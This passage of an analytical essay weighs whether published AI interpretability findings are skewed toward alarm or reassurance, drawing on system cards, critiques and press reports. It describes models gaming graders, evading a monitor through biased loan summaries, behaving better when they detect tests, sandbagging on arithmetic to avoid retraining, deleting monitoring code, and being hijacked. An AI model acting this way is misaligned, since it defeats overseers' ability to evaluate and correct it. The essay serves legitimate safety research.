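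Some safety researchers would answer that a single case is enough when the aim is to learn the worst a model can do, and that the high stakes justify raising the alarm on weak evidence. Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. The player may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we can tell which only from a repeated pattern. They add that lowering the standard of evidence because the stakes are high invites confirmation bias and may damage the field's credibility. They concede that releasing rough findings early is sometimes right because AI models, unlike apes, improve every few months.

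The paper makes a good case that some alarming claims went further than their evidence. It is more limited as evidence that such claims are over-represented. It criticises a selected set of studies and does not count the experiments that found no scheming, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. It also states that it is not arguing that AI scheming is impossible or even unlikely.

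The evidence that Summerfield and colleagues discuss is behavioural. It covers what models wrote and did, including their chains of thought (the working that some models produce before they answer), but not their activations or weights. Interpretability avoids some of the faults they describe, since steering can provide causal evidence that transcripts can't. But it can easily share others. A label such as "strategic manipulation" is the kind of language they warn about, and a team that picks a few vivid transcripts out of thousands is selecting evidence much as Washoe's observers did.

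The history of ape language research also offers a point against the view. Terrace's negative results appeared in *Science*, one of the world's most prominent journals. A null result can be big news when many people believe the opposite, so reassuring findings may become easier to publish once a field is known for alarming claims.

### Whether developers gain from alarm

Critics on both the left and the right claim that AI companies profit from frightening people. They describe three kinds of gain.

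Alarming findings can bring attention and, with it, investment. Richard Seymour writes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of human extinction are also telling the world that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Publishing such findings can also earn a reputation for candour. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a columnist cites research going back to the 1940s, which found that people can make an argument more persuasive by admitting its weaknesses. The columnist also recalls that in 2019 OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous for general release. The company eventually released it, and the warning mainly made people more curious about OpenAI.

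The third is influence on regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture regulators at the expense of start-ups. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of its most advanced models. Sacks responded that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they insisted on their preferred regulations first, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall, a conservative website, reproduces his post in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026).

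Amodei has answered these charges several times. In October 2025 he replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that harming them would make no sense, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were feeding a public backlash against AI. Amodei replied that he had spoken about risks and benefits roughly equally, and that the public's distrust had deeper causes than messaging, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). He added that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a constraint on corporate power. In October he pointed out that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026).

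A four-month delay presumably cost Anthropic revenue, which makes it better evidence of sincerity than a statement. It won't persuade critics who think restricted access was part of the sales pitch.

Raising alarm has also caused problems for Anthropic. Baker blamed Amodei's warnings in particular for opposition to data centres, which the company needs. Sacks told an interviewer in September that if Amodei could not explain how to make advanced AI safe, he should let someone else run the company. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that the debate had added uncertainty to Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The Straits Times column had presented the same plans as a reason for the company to stir up fear. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, follows the company over six months, from a 19,000-word warning essay to what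 she calls a White House shutdown, and describes its position as impossible. A company in this position has motives both to raise alarm and to play it down, and outsiders can't easily tell which are stronger.

To show distortion, critics would have to find claims that were false or that gave a misleading picture of what the company knew, since a motive isn't evidence of distortion. They came closest with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that only selected organisations could use it.

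Some of the criticism offered little argument. NewsX's *'Mythos Drama'* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yann LeCun called the affair "BS from self-delusion". Taken literally, this is a charge of honest error and doesn't support the theory that the affair was a sales pitch. *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is*, a sceptical blog post from Planet Earth and Beyond, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as feeling that "we were played". It also relays a more specific complaint from Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry. She said the announcement used vague language and left out the measurements outsiders would need to check its claims.

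*Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek daily newspaper Ta Nea, collects the critics' figures. Anthropic reported that the model could take full control in 72.4% of attempts to exploit flaws in part of the Firefox browser. A security blogger noticed that this fell to about 4% when two unusually easy flaws were left out. The company had spoken of thousands of previously unknown flaws, but the news site Tom's Hardware later clarified that human experts had reviewed only about 198 of the findings. The security firm AISLE reproduced one of the discoveries with eight openly available models, including a very small one. The well-known security researcher Marcus Hutchins observed that Anthropic had spent nearly $20,000 to find a 27-year-old flaw that the company admitted attackers could not exploit.

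These points vary in strength. AISLE's result is weaker evidence than it seems, because reproducing a flaw that someone has already found is probably easier than finding it first. Hutchins's point is about cost and doesn't make the discovery less real. The Firefox figure and the 198 reviewed findings are better evidence, since in both cases the headline number gave a stronger impression than the details supported. But the Firefox caveat is on page 52 of Anthropic's system card, so the company emphasised the more impressive figure without hiding the other. Informed opinion was also divided. Officials at the security companies Cisco and CrowdStrike, which had worked with the model, called the technology a turning point, and some of the experts whom sceptics cited agreed that it was a real advance.

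These disputes all concern what Mythos Preview can do, not its activations or features, so they show at most that a developer sometimes presents alarming results in a flattering light. Comparable evidence about model internals would show that a set of published episodes was unrepresentative of what the researchers had seen, and no critic mentioned here offers any.

It is also doubtful whether the commercial argument transfers. Seymour's argument fits alarm about a model's power much better than alarm about its defects. Companies may want to buy a tamer version of a model that can break into any browser, because it is obviously powerful as well as frightening, but a model that hides its mistakes from its users is frightening because it is defective. A company could still disclose a defect to gain a reputation for honesty, or to persuade legislators that the whole industry needs rules, but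 the disclosure would raise doubts about its product. Sacks himself wrote in September that the market "already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorized ways". If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to keep quiet about the findings that interpretability is best placed to produce.

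## The case that reassuring findings are over-represented

The opposite view begins with the commercial reason for silence that Sacks described. Only the developer of a closed model has the weights, so nobody else can examine the model's activations without permission. If a team at the company finds signs of concealment, outsiders can't repeat the search and may never learn that it took place. The developer decides whether the finding appears, when, and in what words. Publishing a damaging finding may lose the company customers or attract regulators, so it has much more at stake than a journal editor who turns down a dull result.

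On this view, the public record makes models look better than they are, even though much of it sounds alarming, because companies publish only the findings whose consequences they can accept. Each published finding also suggests that developers can see what is happening inside their models, and the accompanying conclusions may be stronger than the methods justify.

### Company control over publication

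Good evidence, most of it about Google, shows that companies shape what their researchers publish. In December 2020 Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported that Google had introduced a review for "sensitive topics". Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before they worked on subjects such as face analysis, the classification of people by race or political affiliation, and bias in Google's own services. In at least three cases, the company asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

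One of the papers was about content recommendation systems, like those on YouTube. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" but not to hide from the real challenges. In a draft, the authors had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. In the published version, they said that the systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and they removed every reference to Google products.

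Another paper was closer to interpretability because it concerned what a model retains from its training, although the evidence came from the model's outputs. The researchers found that AI could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. They removed a discussion of the legal risks after a review with more than 100 email exchanges, and Google published the paper. Anyone counting published findings would miss this kind of editing, because the finding still appears without the discussion of its implications.

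Google declined to comment on the story. Jeff Dean, a senior vice president, had already defended the company's treatment of a paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. Gebru said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish the paper, while Google said she resigned. Dean objected that the paper dwelt on potential harms and ignored efforts to address them. He also pointed out that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year.

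The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Seven current and former scientists told the newspaper that the company had made vetting stricter to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some papers now faced a six-month embargo, and researchers needed several approvals before they could publish (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). They also could not publish papers that revealed secrets about Gemini, the company's main family of models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. An interpretability study of Gemini is necessarily about how Gemini works, so a rule like this could block it whether its findings were reassuring or damaging.

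Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to the scientists, the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Withholding the OpenAI research is odd if the aim was only to make Google look better than its rivals. But both decisions kept bad news about AI models out of the record, so together they fit the view that reassuring findings are over-represented better than the first would alone.

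Developers can also release a model and say little about it. In August 2025 a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international safety pledges, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without details of its safety tests. When a company publishes no details, outsiders can't tell whether it found no problems, found some or never looked for any.

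None of these reports documents a suppressed interpretability finding. DeepMind's best-known interpretability result from this period was a set of disappointing experiments with SAEs, which the team posted online the month before the Financial Times story. Publishing them is only weak evidence of openness, since the experiments used an open model and the results reflected poorly on a research tool rather than a product.

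### What employees can say

People who know about a finding that a company doesn't publish might still make it public. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that this was too difficult. They wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about the limitations of their systems and the level of various risks (Robson 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*), and that the companies could not be relied on to share it voluntarily (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). The signatories were in a position to know that unpublished information exists, but their letter does not establish that it is worse than what the companies publish.

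In October 2026 two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind over Google's military work drew attention to a contract clause barring them from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some current staff in Britain found the same clause in their contracts and worried that it would stop them from warning the public about AI. Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who left. It had also stopped applying the restriction to new employees after they leave, but left existing contracts unchanged. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying the company has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

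British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure is protected only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show something like a crime or a danger to health and safety. An employee who had seen a leaked memo about a dangerous product would probably feel safe disclosing it, but one who had seen an ambiguous pattern in a model's activations might not.

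Employers also influence what researchers say publicly in gentler ways. In an online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind guessed that large companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them to avoid remarks that would lead to hostile headlines. Communications departments also often insist on the right to edit podcasts. The researcher thought this was normal and said that staff could still speak fairly openly about risks, but advised the public to assume that anyone representing a large company is not fully speaking their mind. Another participant objected that cheerful interviews about alignment give listeners the false impression that scientists have things under control. Dex Hunter-Torricke, who helped craft DeepMind's public messaging until he left in late 2025, told TIME that he "only told half the story" during his career at technology companies.

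Still, companies don't forbid all talk of catastrophe. Nolan (2025) describes a 145-page DeepMind paper that discusses risks that could "permanently destroy humanity". Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with nuclear war (Fortune, 2026). Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 while saying that he expected humans to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment became more robust (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). DeepMind had once been more guarded. After one of its researchers co-wrote a paper about a "fatal" contest between humans and AI, the company asked Vice to remove its name from an article about the paper and said the affiliation had been listed in error.

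These warnings concern future AI in general, so they are poor evidence about how a company treats interpretability findings. A company can tolerate such warnings and still be reluctant to publish evidence that the model it sells today hides its mistakes.

### Detections that reassure

Because a detection is evidence that the method works, publishing one may reassure readers that the developer would catch the same problem next time. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes a similar political argument. It contends that talking about future dangers let AI companies make present ones look smaller and claim that only they could control the technology. A detection inside a closed model could support the same claim, since only the company that built the model can inspect it.

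How much a success should reassure people depends on how many attempts there were. Suppose, as an invented example, that a reader thinks a method is equally likely to be good, finding 70% of cases of concealment, or poor, finding 20%. A developer announces that the method correctly found concealment in a model organism. If this was the only attempt, the reader should now be 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%, confident that the method is good. But suppose the developer made independent attempts on ten such models and would have announced any success. A poor method would then produce an announcement 89% of the time, so the reader's confidence should rise only from 50% to 53%.

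A reader who doesn't know about the other attempts will trust the method too much, and so will read too much into searches that find nothing, which are weak evidence if the method is poor. A record full of successful detections could therefore make people complacent about the models in which developers found nothing.

The field's history gives some grounds for suspicion. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that new findings in mechanistic interpretability have regularly caused excitement, but none has held up over time. Mechanistic interpretability attempts to explain a model's behaviour through its individual neurons and circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together).

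The case begins with feature visualisation, a 2015 technique for finding what individual neurons in an image classifier respond to. Some neurons seemed to respond to recognisable things such as whiskers, but many responded to several unrelated things, and visualisations that nobody had cherry-picked were often too strange to match to any human concept. Saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's decision, also looked convincing. But in 2020 researchers replaced the values in different layers of a model with random ones and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could hardly have been showing what the model had learned.

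Research on language models produced similar disappointments. In 2021 researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in BERT. When they used a different dataset, the pattern disappeared and the neuron responded most to other kinds of sentence. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in a particular task. The components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, which suggested that other parts of the model were involved too. Hendrycks and Hiscott end their list with SAEs and DeepMind's decision to give them a lower priority.

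This is roughly what one would expect if striking results appear quickly and the checks that undermine them come later. But ordinary science in a young field looks the same, and the list includes only disappointments. Hendrycks and Hiscott also promote an alternative, representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons. They say it has already made models more honest and harder to attack. Those are positive results about a safety tool, reported by people who helped develop it, so they deserve the same suspicion.

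Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt, on theoretical grounds, that anyone could compress an advanced model's terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any such summary would leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. If so, an explanation could describe a model's everyday behaviour accurately but give false comfort about the rare situations that matter most.

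Potts, answering sceptics in general, considers this sort of pessimism premature. He argues that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. He also rejects the claim that the field has produced nothing useful. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing a network's decisions and used it to find the best image classifier of its time. The discovery of "induction heads", components that help a language model continue patterns it has already seen, later led to better designs for a different kind of model.

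These examples count against the claim by Hendrycks and Hiscott that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". But the examples are about making models work better, and Potts concedes most of their point on safety. He writes that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely in the near term on a huge amount of adversarial testing of its behaviour and treat interpretability mainly as a long-term investment. He also advises the field to diversify away from AI safety.

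In 2025, a harsh critic of interpretability and an enthusiast agreed that safety assessments could not yet rely on it much. Anyone who felt safer that year because a developer had detected something was probably more confident than the evidence justified. But both essays predate the 2026 system cards, and newer methods may deserve more confidence. The argument also depends on how people react to detections, and neither essay offers evidence about that. Most readers of a story about a deceptive model may well come away more worried.

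### Verdicts that go further than the evidence

A developer can also publish everything it found and still draw too reassuring a conclusion. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic judges the risk from misalignment to be "very low", although higher than for models before Mythos Preview. A published critique argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, though it praises the card as unusually thorough and candid and does not claim that the model is unsafe.

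Part of the critique concerns what a model's written reasoning leaves out. In about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training episodes, Anthropic found written reasoning in which the model speculated about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Using an activation verbalizer, its researchers found signs that the model was representing a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In about 0.5% of episodes, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

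The critique compares the 0.1% with the 0.5%, since both concern attempts to game the grading, and concludes that monitoring the written reasoning catches only some of them. The comparison is loose by the critique's own account, because the higher figure depends on how the researchers prompted the verbalizer and includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless. The internal signs might also be spurious, in which case the tool meant to catch what monitoring the written reasoning misses would be unreliable too.

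Anthropic warns that written reasoning alone may not be enough to monitor this behaviour. It is somewhat reassured by another test, in which Opus 4.8 was bad at following instructions about what to include in its reasoning or leave out. A model that can't control its reasoning should have difficulty deliberately hiding things there. According to the critique, this protects only against deliberate hiding, and some considerations may influence the model without appearing in the text.

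The critique is stronger on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in real use. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. To see whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested. Opus 4.8 then became moderately more willing to cooperate with misuse, and more prone to deceive without prompting and to leave out important information. Anthropic interpreted this to mean that awareness of being tested may make the model modestly more honest and thorough.

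As a control, Anthropic suppressed directions that had no relevant meaning. One of these reduced the model's remarks about being tested roughly as much as the real directions did, so the drop may have come merely from disturbing the activations. The critique argues that the verdict is weakened whether or not the effect of evaluation awareness is real. If it is real, the model behaves somewhat better when it notices a test, and the scores overstate how well it will behave in use. If it isn't, the experiment can't show whether the scores are inflated. This seems right, but the second possibility only removes a reason for confidence and gives no reason to think that the model behaves worse outside tests.

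The last complaint is that Anthropic relied heavily on one Claude model to judge another. Opus 4.7 summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well Opus 4.8 followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 also questioned Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 automated audit sessions. Anthropic checked for favouritism by testing whether Opus 4.7 gave higher marks to work labelled as Claude's, but this check could not detect problems that related models might all overlook. Agreement among such judges therefore adds less evidence than it appears to, as do repeated searches with the same SAE. The UK institute and the company Andon Labs provided tests that were more independent but smaller in scale.

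Anthropic's uncertain methods could also have made Opus 4.8 look worse than it is. The 5% figure may be too high, because a verbalizer can invent details, or too low, as Anthropic says, because the researchers examined only a fraction of the words in each transcript. The critique also depends on facts that Anthropic disclosed, including the awkward result of the control experiment. The summary is reassuring although the evidence is mixed, so it will mainly mislead people who read only the summary.

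### Damaging findings that developers publish

Companies sometimes publish results that could hurt them. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic reports that attackers who tried to hijack the model while it was operating a computer succeeded 57% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. The figure for Opus 4.7 was 14.3%. A business considering letting the model use its computers might well decide against it after reading this.

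Disclosures about a model's internals are better evidence of candour than disclosures of attack success rates. Outsiders can attack a model and measure the success rate themselves, so a company that hid a high figure would risk exposure. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 seemed to represent a grader in 5% of sampled training episodes. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this, so Anthropic could have left it out at little risk.

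Even so, published findings are a poor guide to how bad the unpublished ones are. In the earlier example, research teams searched 1,000 models and made 220 detections. Suppose 20 of these were serious enough to threaten a product launch, and companies published 80% of the milder detections but only 10% of the serious ones. The public would see 160 mild detections and 2 serious ones, so about 1% of published detections would be serious, compared with 9% of all detections. If companies also held back most null searches, the public record would overstate how often searches find something and understate how bad the worst findings are.

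The evidence on developers also needs to be read company by company, because how one company handles bad news doesn't show how another does. Most of the evidence of candour comes from Anthropic's disclosures, and most of the evidence of control comes from Google, including its edits to papers in 2020.

Leaks are a partial check on companies withholding findings. Reuters learned about Google's edits from staff and internal correspondence, and the Financial Times relied on current and former scientists. No comparable leak about a withheld interpretability finding seems to have appeared, even though researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have resigned publicly in recent months over the dangers of AI, according to IBTimes UK. If a company had hidden a dramatic finding, one of them might have mentioned it.

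Finding no leaks counts somewhat against large-scale suppression, but how much depends on how likely a leak would have been. Few people may know about a particular investigation, their contracts may discourage them from talking, and they may not be sure what they saw. A researcher who drops an investigation before writing it up also leaves no draft for a journalist to compare with a published version.

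## The case that detections dominate without any publication bias

Alarming findings could outnumber reassuring ones even if every research team published every result. The presence of a concerning property may be easier to show than its absence. Researchers also tend to examine a model's internals after it has misbehaved. Finally, the models may actually have the properties that researchers report.

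### Showing presence and showing absence

A team needs only one well-supported example to show that a model sometimes conceals its failures, but showing that it never does would require ruling out concealment on every input, in whatever form the model might represent it.

Suppose a model conceals something in one transcript in 1,000, and a team examines 10,000 transcripts with a method that catches 70% of such cases. The team should expect about seven detections, and the chance that it gets none is below 0.1%. It can truthfully report that it found concealment in the model, although 99.9% of the transcripts contained none. If teams did this for many such models and published everything, nearly every report would contain a detection.

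Mahran (2026) states the asymmetry formally in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Let φ(*s*) be the model's representation of an input *s*, and let *p* be a probe that reads it. If *p* gives different outputs for two inputs, the model must represent them differently, because a function can't give two outputs for the same value. If the outputs are the same, the representations may still differ. For example, a probe that adds two activations gives 4 for both (1, 3) and (2, 2). A probe can therefore rule out a difference only if it loses no information about the representation. The argument is hard to dispute, but a positive result guarantees little about which property is present. A probe that separates honest transcripts from deceptive ones shows that the model represents them differently, but the difference might be one of tone or topic.

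Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025) that rigorously proving the absence of deception circuits "seems incredibly hard", because researchers might have missed them. A commenter suggested that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest. Another replied that no explanation so far accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models it covered.

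Researchers can guarantee the absence of a property in some very small models. *Compact proofs of model performance* describes how researchers reverse-engineered 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of several numbers, and used what they learned to prove a minimum accuracy, and therefore a maximum error rate. Such a proof needs an exact definition of the property, which nobody has for concealment. In place of proof, researchers can use a method that has reliably found the property in examples where they already knew the answer.

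### Labelled examples of deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate detectors of strategic deception. Strategic deception means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome, so a model that is merely mistaken doesn't count.

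Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. It is often hard to tell which of these a model's behaviour more closely resembles. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decisions. They rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or training may have given it a habit of writing harshly about some people. To find out, researchers would have to vary the circumstances and see whether the behaviour depends on what the model expects others to believe. The same doubt applies to the sleeper agent described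 earlier, so the probe that accurately identified its triggers may have detected a reflex.

Role-play causes a different problem. Models have rarely deceived anyone in their usual helpful persona, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage deception. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, and the president asks whether they are safe after a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label the answer dishonest, but the model may only have been playing a character. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. The larger, newer models generally found them much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably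 written the role-play prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what a model believes, so that an apparent lie is sincere. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. When they later told it that it could stop role-playing, it usually still identified as Qwen. The same sentence almost always ended the role-play in MASK, and it also worked when the researchers had told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen.

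People can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they know roughly what it wants. With a language model, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals. A chatbot also does little except talk, so when it contradicts itself, no action shows which statement it believes.

Smith and colleagues assess five ways around these problems and find them useful but insufficient. One is to look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. Such statements are easier to elicit, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. A model can also mislead people without saying anything false, as the loan model perhaps did. Another is to take labels from the chain of thought, where current models that deceive strategically usually state their intention. But this labels any deception the chain of thought doesn't mention as honest, so a detector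 that only recognised talk of deceiving would appear to work perfectly.

To make a model organism whose lies are known in advance, researchers can try training a model on invented documents until it accepts a false claim, then training it to lie about what it believes. But the documents don't always implant the belief, especially if the claim is implausible, and once a model has learned to hide a belief, it is harder to check that the belief is there. Studying agents in realistic tasks lets researchers compare what a model does with what it says, but each action then has more rival explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all. The last option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they work on serious ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this might succeed, but without genuine examples, nobody could confirm that it had.

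Even perfect labels would be of limited use if a model's deceptions had nothing in common internally. A chess program may often play a certain kind of attack without containing any component for that attack, because each move comes from a separate search. Angelou and Smith argue in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025) that even much more progress in interpretability would not produce a reliable detector, because nobody knows how to connect a network's circuits with its intentions.

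All this makes null searches hard to trust, but it weakens detections too. If researchers can't confirm which examples are real deception, they can't measure how often a method reports deception that isn't there, and the one example they consider well supported may not be. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to take strong action, even if the method behind it has strong support, and that persuasive evidence would have to rest at least partly on behaviour people can understand.

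Teams can publish null searches even though absence is hard to prove, because they can report that they searched and found nothing without claiming to have proved absence. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, full publication would put 780 null searches beside the 220 detections. If teams leave out null searches because they seem inconclusive, the asymmetry between proving presence and proving absence becomes a cause of publication bias. The asymmetry can produce an excess of detections without publication bias when a report reduces thousands of transcripts to one finding about a model, but stating the number of transcripts searched would largely correct that impression.

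### Starting from known misconduct

If internal evidence persuades people only when behaviour supports it, researchers have good reason to begin with behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about "model forensics", gives the example of a company that catches its model deleting code that monitors it. If the model was trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that blocks destructive actions until a user approves them should be enough. But the model may have meant to escape oversight, in which case it would get around the filter and the company would need more expensive measures.

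*Model Incrimination* (2026) presents six settings in which models act in concerning ways, as practice for such investigations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also lists explaining harmful actions as one way its work could help. The Mythos Preview episode described earlier likewise involves both an active feature and conduct visible in the transcript.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 transcripts, and complaints and automated checks have identified 20 in which the model misled a user. The interpretability team examines those 20, finds a concealment feature active in 18, and publishes all 20 results. Detections make up 90% of this record without any publication bias.

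The 90% applies only to transcripts that the developer already knew were bad. Nobody has checked the feature in the other 99,980. If the team randomly sampled 1,000 of those and found the feature active in 5, it could estimate about 500 detections among the 99,980, though some would probably be false. If it found the feature active in 900, the feature would be as common in ordinary work as in misconduct, and the 18 detections would not help explain what went wrong.

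So the record can be full of detections even if nobody has held back a null search. This is still a selection effect, because the team chose transcripts already known to contain misconduct. It arises before anyone decides whether to publish, so publishing every result would not remove it. Nor could a reader correct for it by knowing the exact chances of publication for detections and null searches. To remove it, the team would have to examine transcripts chosen without regard to the model's behaviour. Transcripts chosen for misconduct can be used to investigate it, but not to estimate how often it occurs.

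Starting from misconduct also doesn't guarantee an alarming result. *Why did my model do that* considers a coding agent that introduces a bug into the code that monitors it. This looks like scheming, but the agent may have been confused or made a mistake. The post calls for methods that can exonerate a model as well as incriminate it.

The choice of which concepts to look for has a similar effect. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Xeno-Interpretability* that the literature is not "an unbiased census of model representations", because most methods start from something researchers can already name. Their main thesis, that models may use concepts no human has, is speculative, but the point about sampling doesn't depend on it. This selection could hide bad news as easily as good news, since researchers won't look for a dangerous tendency that nobody has named.

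### Whether the models have these properties

The simplest explanation for so many reports of concerning properties is that the models have them. Evidence for this should come from behaviour, independently of the internal method that produced the reports, because a method can't confirm its own results. Ideally, researchers would count misconduct across a defined set of tasks, include controls, and test whether misconduct varies with the model's incentives.

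Some behavioural evidence exists. Even Summerfield and colleagues accept the finding that o3 usually tried to cheat at chess. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which models showed early signs of being able to scheme, and one in which modern training did not eliminate scheming. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that real examples of long-predicted safety problems were starting to appear.

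Good behaviour is weaker evidence. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) observes that people routinely infer a model's underlying alignment from its compliance in a finite set of tests, and rarely examine that inference. Models with different aims might pass the same tests, so behavioural research also has an asymmetry between presence and absence.

Without any selection, concerning properties would have to be extremely common for detections to dominate. In the earlier illustration, selective publication produced a record in which 69% of the results were detections. To get the same share with every result published and the same error rates, the proportion of models that conceal things would have to be

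*p* = (0.69 − 0.1) / (0.7 − 0.1) ≈ 0.98.

A figure of 98% is conceivable if a single episode anywhere in a model's transcripts is enough to count, but much less plausible as a claim about how models usually behave.

Proof that a model misbehaved also doesn't confirm a particular internal explanation of the behavior. In one test, models could read that their developer would not deploy any model that scored above 50% on arithmetic, and would remove its knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes underperformed. One group varied the prompt and concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of the underperformance. A researcher who had worked on a larger study disagreed about o3, arguing that a merely confused model would also have underperformed when a high score had various other consequences, and o3 had not.

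Both sides agreed that o3 had underperformed. Suppose that an SAE feature labelled "self-preservation" had been active at the time. It might have been driving the behaviour, or it might have become active because a confused model was reading about the loss of its own knowledge. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but an experiment could distinguish them if they predicted different results. For example, suppressing the feature should raise the scores if the feature drives the underperformance, but not if it only reflects what the model is reading. Redwood Research expects internal evidence to be most persuasive when it supports or undercuts an interpretation of behaviour that people can see for themselves.

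It is not yet clear that current tools are good at revealing why models behave as they do. In *Would This Change Your Answer*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models and tested how it changed when they edited the prompt. AI agents with tools for reading activations predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. The agents may have used the tools poorly, and editing a prompt can test only some kinds of explanation. But tools that revealed why the models behaved as they did should have given the agents some advantage.

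## What developers' system cards report about model internals

The three explanations lead to different predictions about system cards. If alarming findings attract more attention, the cards should report many detections and few searches that found nothing. If developers prefer to reassure, null searches and comforting results should be easy to find. If absence is just hard to show, the null searches should be heavily qualified. Anthropic's cards are useful for testing these predictions because the company has examined the internals of successive models and describes the work in detail.

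The cards for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are the easiest to compare because Anthropic used nearly the same tools for both: a sparse autoencoder on one layer, steering with directions taken from contrasting prompts, and an activation verbalizer. Anthropic called the verbalizer an "activation oracle" in the Opus 4.6 card.

### A tally of two cards

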